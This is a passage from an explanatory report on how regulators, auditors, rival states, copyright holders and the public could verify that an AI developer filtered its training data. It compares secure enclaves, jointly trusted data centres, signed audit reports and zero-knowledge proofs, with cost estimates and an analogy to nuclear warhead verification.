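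The auditor has the opposite concern, that the developer has rigged the computer to display "zero" whatever the corpus contains. If the auditor supplies the computer, the developer may worry that it contains a hidden transmitter. One remedy is to buy 20 identical servers, choose one at random for the audit, and let both sides take the other 19 apart. If one side tampers with a single server, there is a 95% chance that the other side will examine it. This doesn't help if the manufacturer has tampered with all 20 in a way that neither side can recognise, or if someone alters the chosen server after the draw.

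### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip designed to keep a program's data secret even from the computer's owner. The trusted processor in Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom was an enclave of this kind, and some Nvidia GPUs now offer a similar feature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using them so that a computer runs only code both sides have approved, without either side seeing the other's secrets. For a filter, the procedure could be:

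1. The developer and the auditor read the filter program and agree on its hash.
2. The chip loads the program into protected memory and calculates the hash itself.
3. The chip signs this hash, along with a random number from the auditor, using a private key that never leaves the chip. This signed message is called an attestation.
4. Both sides check the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The developer then gives the enclave the key to decrypt the corpus.
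5. The program outputs the root and the verdict, signed in a way that ties them to the attestation.

The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old attestation. An enclave adds far less work than a cryptographic proof because the chip runs the filter normally and signs only the result.

Both sides have to trust the manufacturer's design and its handling of keys. They also have to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's private key, since anyone who had it could sign a false verdict. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that the attack could also undermine attestations for Nvidia GPUs.

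The attack requires physical access, so the enclave's location matters. A developer that runs the enclave in its own building has the access and a reason to cheat. If the enclave is in the auditor's building, the auditor could use the same attack to read the corpus. A cloud company that neither side controls is a better host, but even that may not be enough against a state. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and add that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

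### A data centre both sides trust

If neither side trusts the other's building or chips, they can equip a building together. Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak information about the workload. Each side would inspect the equipment before installation and help guard the site, which would have no outside connections. The developer would bring in the documents, code and weights, and only results that both sides approved would leave.

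A small site would be enough to check the filter and a sample of the training. 80 GPUs could filter the running example's corpus in seven hours and replay 4% of the training steps in about six days. Baker and colleagues also envisage small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and they list building them among the main remaining tasks.

The difficulty is agreeing that the site is secure. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve, because each government has to rule out hidden flaws in the chips, software and building. But they stress that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Two governments willing to let inspectors in could start with guards and cameras while engineers worked on better chips.

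| Arrangement | What the auditor has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection room | The developer's machines show the right files and run searches honestly | The inspectors keep what they read to themselves |
| Verdict-only machine | Nobody has rigged the hardware | The program doesn't encode documents in its answer, and the hardware stores or sends nothing |
| Secure enclave | The chip's design is sound and nobody has extracted its key | The same, and the approved program has no hidden leak |
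| Mutually trusted data centre | Neither side nor a supplier has tampered with the site | The same, and the rules on results prevent leaks |

Employees could help establish whether the inspected documents are the ones the developer trained on. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, as do Baker and colleagues, and these need no new technology. Baker and colleagues would keep whistleblowers' reports narrow in scope and out of public view, so that an employee could report a second, hidden corpus without publishing the inspected one.

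### How secrets get out

A regulator that collects confidential data becomes a target for attackers. In April 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told Congress that intruders had gained access to its executives' and staff's emails, which included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Some large banks then reportedly cut back on sending it information electronically. Encryption and access controls help, but not holding the data is more reliable. If an inspector leaves the developer's building with only a root and a verdict, a later breach of the regulator can't expose the corpus.

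Secrets can also leak when inspectors change jobs, even if leaking them is a crime. In 2014, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague and used them in his work for Goldman's clients. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

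A developer's rival can also buy into a private auditor. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors, and hired its chief executive. Google, a major customer, was soon reportedly planning to move its work elsewhere. A developer can require an auditor's staff to wait before working for rivals, and require the auditor to return or destroy all the developer's material if the auditor's ownership changes. It can also show the auditor only verdicts, not the documents, so that staff have little to take to a new employer.

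Information that a developer gives to a government can also leak through public-records requests. US law exempts confidential business information from release, and in 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing. The exemption does not prevent mistakes, however. In 1982, the US Environmental Protection Agency answered a request by accidentally releasing the secret formula of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup to a lawyer for a competitor.

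Court cases carry a similar risk because filings are normally public. Judges manage it by letting the parties black out confidential passages. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) notes that the key testimony about OpenAI's search abilities was largely redacted in the public documents. The redaction protects OpenAI but prevents outsiders from judging the newspapers' accusation for themselves.

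Personal data is harder to protect by contract, because the people it describes did not agree to the inspection. When the newspapers also sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI accused them of trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, as the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports. The judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users once identifying details were removed and a protective order limited who could see the rest.

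OpenAI then used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. The judge calculated that this came to over a thousand per affected conversation and, according to News Plaintiffs, called the data "unusable".

Redaction would be an even bigger problem in a filter audit. If the developer blacks out a name, the document no longer matches its hash in the tree, and the filter may give it a different score. The developer can avoid this by removing personal details before committing to the corpus and training on it, so that the auditor checks the same text the model is trained on. For details that have to stay in, a verdict-only machine protects people better than redaction because it can check the complete document without showing it to anyone.

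## Which verifiers need which property

Inspection works only for a verifier whom the developer or the law will let in. Verifiers also differ in how much they can spend and whom they have to persuade. Three questions settle most of what each one needs:

1. May this verifier see the data?
2. Can it afford to repeat the work?
3. Does it have to convince people who don't trust it?

A verifier that isn't allowed to see the data needs zero knowledge or some other arrangement that hides the data. A verifier that lacks the resources to repeat the filtering needs succinctness, unless checking a random sample is enough. A verifier that has to convince people who don't trust it needs evidence that anyone can check. The developer's competitors could also see this evidence, so it must be zero-knowledge unless the corpus is public.

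Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different answers to the first question. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that can be trusted with the data and leave confidentiality to future work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expects developers to refuse to share their data, and designs a scheme for a verifier that never sees the raw data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* treats the two cases as separate problems.

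Ernstberger and colleagues offer a flow chart for deciding whether an application needs a proof. The answer depends on whether both sides can rely on a trusted entity, whether incentives alone would keep the prover honest, and whether any input is confidential. They classify four of the six blockchain uses in their survey as not needing zero knowledge, but list machine learning among the uses that do. The chart assumes one prover and one verifier, so it doesn't cover this section's third question, which matters a great deal for filtering.

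### A regulator with a legal right to look

A regulator with statutory access needs neither succinctness nor zero knowledge for statement 1, that every retained document passes the filter, because it is allowed to see the data and can afford to re-run the filter. In the running example, checking 50 corpora of a billion documents each would cost about $70,000 in GPU time, the same as a single plain succinct proof at an overhead of 50.

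To check Statement 2, that the developer trained on nothing else, the regulator can replay a random 4% of the training steps for about $29,000 and accept the small gaps that sampling leaves. The case for a plain succinct proof looks stronger for this statement, because the regulator is allowed to see the data but can't routinely spend $725,000 to repeat a training run. But at an overhead of 40, the proof would cost the developer $29 million.

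Auditing and secrecy conflict for a developer who fears leaks, but a regulator with legal powers doesn't need the developer's consent to an audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues call the conflict intractable, though the history of auditing they give suggests it isn't. The British Parliament required audited financial statements in 1844, and financial auditing is now an industry worth over $100 billion, whose staff read confidential accounts every day.

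The third question matters less here, since a regulator can usually act on its own findings. It matters more if the public suspects the regulator of favouring a national champion, or if a foreign regulator wants to rely on the result.

### An auditor whom the developer pays

A hired auditor may also see the data and re-run the filter, so it needs no proof itself, but convincing the people who read its report is harder.

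In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues point out that the company under audit pays the auditor, and that someone could coerce the auditor into approving a model. They want proofs that the public can verify. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024) calls the payment a serious conflict of interest and doubts that companies would give even an auditor unrestricted access.

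The point about access matters little when a developer has chosen to hire an auditor. It applies to a developer that refuses to hire one, but without a law, nobody can make that developer produce a proof either.

Garg and colleagues also argue that models change continuously and auditors are expensive. An auditor can easily update a filter audit by checking only the new documents. Running the filter on 50 million new documents costs about $70. A proof for each update would cost many times more, so proofs save money only if they replace a lot of staff time.

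A proof could help with the remaining conflict of interest, but zero-knowledge proofs of training are still far from handling large models. Garg and colleagues tested theirs on logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, with 250,000 records. The main phase of proving took about an hour, compared with two or three seconds for training, and Policharla puts the overhead at a factor of about 4,000. Because someone has to verify a model's training only once, Garg and colleagues accepted slower checking and a larger proof to reduce the prover's work. Their proof is less than a tenth the size of the training data, but for the 4-terabyte corpus that could still mean up to 400 gigabytes.

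### What a signed report lacks

Suppose an auditor signs a statement that it ran a given filter on the corpus with a given root and that the filter removed nothing. Readers can check the signature, but this confirms only who made the statement. With a public proof, they can check the result themselves, even if they know nothing about whoever produced the proof.

However, the proof replaces only that one sentence of the report. An auditor can also say where the files came from, whether the filter works well, and what the developer's employees said in interviews. If a captured auditor certifies a root unrelated to the training run, a valid proof about that root makes the deception more convincing.

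An auditor's honest errors, such as running an old version of the filter or connecting the wrong drive, are easier to deal with. If the report includes the root and the filter's hash, a second auditor can repeat the work for $1,400 and discover the mistake. Proof software also has errors, and finding them takes rarer skills.

Hiring more auditors reduces the risk of a false report but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a corpus and a 1% chance of leaking it. If these risks are independent, three auditors would all be wrong only once in 8,000 cases, but the chance of a leak rises to about 3%. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this trade-off because any number of people can check it without seeing the corpus.

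The risks may not be independent if the developer chooses and pays all three auditors. A regulator can fix part of this by choosing the auditors itself and charging the developer a fee. Another remedy is to run the audit in a secure enclave. Outsiders then don't have to trust the auditor's staff or computers, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes, but they do have to trust the chip.

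A public proof becomes worth paying for when readers believe the developer could influence any auditor it let in. In the running example, the proof would cost about $100,000 to $130,000 at the overhead Song reports and use as much GPU time as 71 to 93 separate re-runs.

### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

The strongest case for zero knowledge comes from nuclear arms control. Past treaties between the United States and Russia counted deployed weapons by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one.

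The older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, hides the data and shows a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* notes that the inspector might secretly extract the data, and the owner might rig the device to approve an innocuous object. A computer that displays only a filter's verdict raises the same two concerns.

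*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a method that never records the secret. In its marble example, Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them to check that she has done this. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

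If each bag holds 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 713, Bob counts 753 in both. He learns that the bags match, but he can't work out how many marbles each bag held because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

The three researchers developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The bags become a reference warhead and an object to be tested, and the marbles become neutrons. The inspection works roughly as follows:

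1. The two sides agree on a total count, say 1,200 for every detector.
2. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the warhead's image. Where the warhead would let through enough neutrons for a count of 500, the owner preloads 700.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which object.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and both sides read the detectors.

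A genuine warhead gives about 1,200 everywhere, with random variation. As in the simulator test, the inspector could have made up such numbers in advance, and so learns nothing about the design from seeing them.

A cheating owner could prepare a fake warhead with a matching fake preload. With one reference warhead and one tested object, the inspector has a 50% chance of pairing the fake preload with the reference warhead, which would expose the cheat. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

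In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the principle with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The method confirmed that an identical arrangement of cubes matched, and it could detect significant differences.

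They also calculated how often cheating would succeed with several objects. Suppose nine of ten objects are fake, and a mismatched preload goes undetected 10% of the time. The owner succeeds if the one genuine preload is paired with the genuine warhead, which has a probability of 1/10. Otherwise, the owner succeeds only if a measurement error hides the mismatch. The total chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, which repeated tests can reduce.

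*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes weaknesses in this protocol. The protocol only compares objects with one another, so without a reference warhead that inspectors already trust, the objects could all match because they are all empty containers. A failed test also reveals information, because the image and its negative no longer cancel out. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detectors would show the entire preload.

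Even so, warhead inspection is a case where zero knowledge is worth a great deal of trouble. One look can permanently reveal a secret, and no court has authority over both sides to punish a leak. A promise of confidentiality doesn't help, because the inspector is the party that must not learn the secret.

### Filtering under a treaty

A rival state checking another state's filter is in much the same position. It is not allowed to see the corpus or the weights, though it has ample compute to re-run the filter.

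In some ways, the cryptographic problem is easier than warhead verification. Hashing a document involves no measurement error, and a developer can check its own proof before sending it, so a failed attempt reveals nothing. A single proof can reduce the chance of successful cheating to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The two states would have to agree on the cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads with commitments and succinct zero-knowledge proofs. It supports GOST, a Russian hash standard, and uses "dual-trust" combiners, which join two hash functions so that neither side has to rely only on the function the other chose. The simplest combiner publishes both hashes. A cheater would have to break both functions to swap a document, but the document stays secret only if both functions hide it, which is another reason to salt the document.

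The reference problem is harder than the cryptography. A root doesn't prove which corpus the developer trained on, just as a matching preload doesn't prove that the reference warhead is real, so someone also has to check the training.

Shavit proposes checking training at a jointly trusted site like the one Scher and Thiergart describe. The developer first hands over hashes of its training record and later brings the data to the site, and only the verdict leaves. So even a verifier without access to the data doesn't necessarily need a zero-knowledge proof. Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs as too inefficient for large training runs. Any government can now afford proofs about a filter, but if the two sides have already built a trusted site to check the training, running the filter there takes only seven more hours on 80 GPUs.

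A zero-knowledge proof would be more useful if the states couldn't agree on a site. They would then also need zero-knowledge checks of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept for these checks to take about three years.

Another problem is what a state could do outside the declared run. Baker and colleagues divide verification between states into checking the declared uses of computing power and checking that there are no large undeclared ones. Their scope would cover a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but might not cover a rule about all of it, since breaking that rule could take very little computing power.

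A filtering claim is a rule about all of the data. In the running example, training the 70-billion-parameter model further on 300 million tokens of hazardous text would take 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (3×10⁸), or about 1.3×10²⁰, operations. That is less than 90 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $220. The much smaller filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted training on that much text, but ten times as much would still cost only about $2,200.

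A state that wanted hazardous knowledge in a model for its own use could pass every check and add the knowledge afterwards, using so little computing that a treaty would be unlikely to detect it. Verified filtering therefore makes more sense in a treaty about models that each state's companies offer to the public. The aim there is to keep the knowledge from criminals and terrorists, which both states can want even if they don't trust each other.

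### A copyright holder

A publisher or author may want to check whether a developer filtered out their work. The claim to prove is statement 1 with a different filter, such as one that removes any document sharing 50 consecutive words with a listed book.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* opens with this case. Today, the rights holder has to persuade the developer to let a third party examine the data. Finding one that both sides accept is difficult, and the cost often makes the search impractical. With ZkAudit, the developer would answer the question itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof.

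That argument is persuasive for an author without money for a lawsuit. It is weaker in court, because a judge can order an inspection without the two sides agreeing on an expert. The newspapers suing OpenAI sent their own experts, though few individual authors could afford to.

Before a lawsuit, the rights holder isn't allowed to see the data, so the proof must be zero-knowledge. Some succinctness is useful even with only one verifier, because it keeps the exchange to a practical size. If the rights holder later wants to show the proof to a judge, the proof must also be one that the rights holder couldn't have forged.

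A text search, such as a blocklist check, is relatively easy to prove. Proving one over the whole corpus would take about 46 laptop-days with Lattice Jolt, once that system offers zero knowledge.

Choosing the search is harder, because a developer could store a book with slightly altered spelling and the proof would correctly show no match. A human expert browsing the files might notice the changes. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges that its system doesn't protect against manipulation of the data itself. The system has been demonstrated only on recommender systems and image classifiers, not on language models.

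### Customers and the public

Customers and members of the public are the only verifiers here that clearly need both zero knowledge and succinctness. They need zero knowledge because they aren't allowed to see a confidential corpus, and succinctness because most of them can't re-run the filter and they have no reason to trust one another's checks.

Most customers will never check a proof themselves. Choi and colleagues compare outside verification of AI models to Apple's App Store, which checks apps for malicious code on its users' behalf. Customers who already trust a regulator or auditor in this way gain little from a proof. The main people checking it would be researchers, journalists and large customers with technical staff, who could warn others if it failed.

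A proof about a random sample of documents may be enough for these readers. The developer could publish a hiding commitment to the corpus, then use a public source of randomness to choose 3 million documents. It would prove in zero knowledge that these documents belong to the committed corpus and pass the filter. Running the filter on them takes 1.7 GPU-hours, so at the overhead Song reports, the proof would cost about $300 to $400 plus any fixed costs. If the proof verifies, anyone can conclude with 95% confidence that the corpus contains fewer than about 1,000 documents that the filter would remove.

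As with an auditor's sample, the developer has to register a single commitment before the sample is drawn. The sample would miss ten hidden documents about 97% of the time, so if even ten matter, the developer would have to prove that it ran the filter on the whole corpus.

A customer also cannot tell whether an answer came from the audited model, a problem Garg and colleagues illustrate by comparing AI with finance. Readers of a company's audited balance sheet see the same document that the auditor approved, whereas a chatbot's user sees only answers, which the company could produce with a different model. The user therefore needs evidence that connects the data to the model and the model to the answer. Systems such as FlashProve can provide evidence of the second connection. Users still depend on inspectors for the first, since nobody can yet prove the training of a large language model.

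If the developer publishes the corpus, any member of the public can re-run the filter for $1,400, and the developer has nothing to hide. A succinct proof without zero knowledge suits this case, but only if enough people would otherwise re-run the filter independently.

### Committing now and proving later

A developer doesn't have to choose between inspection and proof at the outset. It can combine them in three stages:

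1. Before training, the developer publishes a hiding commitment to the retained corpus and a hash of the exact filter.
2. The regulator or an auditor inspects the files, recomputes the root, runs the filter and signs a report that names both hashes.
3. If people later have reason to doubt the report, the developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof about the same root.

The inspector confirms that the root belongs to the files in the training system, which the proof can't do. The proof, if it is ever needed, lets outsiders check the filtering without trusting the inspector. The published root also makes it risky for an inspector to lie about the filter's result, because a second inspector or a later proof could expose the lie.

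The first stage costs very little. An ordinary salted hash tree is good enough, because proving the hashing later would take only about two GPU-days, or $120. Shavit similarly suggests that responsible companies start publishing hashes of their training records now. This would test the method and help make it standard practice, though it wouldn't show that the companies hadn't trained other models in secret.

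Waiting can also make the proof cheaper. Proving the filter in the running example would have cost at least $14 million at the overhead Arun and colleagues gave in early 2025, but less than 1% of that at the overhead Song reported in 2026. These figures describe different systems, but a developer that committed in 2025 and waited to prove the filtering would have saved most of the cost.

The developer has to prepare for the third stage from the start. It must run a version of the filter that a proof system can reproduce exactly, and keep that filter, the corpus and the salts. For statement 2, it must also keep checkpoints and a record of the training steps, because it can't reconstruct them later without repeating the run.

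If the developer has to delete a document because someone has the right to have their personal data removed, it can keep the document's salted hash but can no longer prove that the document would have passed the filter. A later proof would have to leave out such documents and state how many there were. An inspector who ran the filter before the deletion can vouch for them, which is a reason to inspect early.

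This design suits a developer whose main verifier is a regulator but whose customers might later want more. A rival state can't use the first two stages unless it trusts the inspector, so the design doesn't suit that kind of verifier.

### Verifiers and methods compared

The costs below are for GPU time in the running example and leave out staff, lawyers and buildings.

| Verifier | Property needed | Cheapest adequate method |
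|---|---|---|
| Regulator with statutory access | Neither | Re-run the filter ($1,400) and replay a sample of training steps ($29,000 for 4%) |
| Auditor paid by the developer | Neither for the auditor; both for readers who distrust every auditor the developer would admit | The same checks, with a signed report that names a published root so that others can repeat them |
| Rival state under a treaty | Zero knowledge, or a site that hides the data equally well | Run the filter and replay training steps in a data centre that both sides have secured |
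| Copyright holder before a lawsuit | Zero knowledge, with enough succinctness to keep the exchange practical | A search by an expert whom both sides accept; failing that, a zero-knowledge proof of the search |
| Copyright holder with a court order | Neither | A search in an inspection room |
| Customers and the public, confidential corpus | Both, unless they trust a regulator or auditor | A signed report, plus a public zero-knowledge proof for a random sample ($300–400) or the whole corpus ($100,000–130,000) |
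| Customers and the public, published corpus | Succinctness, and only if many people want to check | A re-run by anyone who doubts the claim ($1,400); a plain succinct proof ($70,000) if it replaces more than about 50 re-runs |
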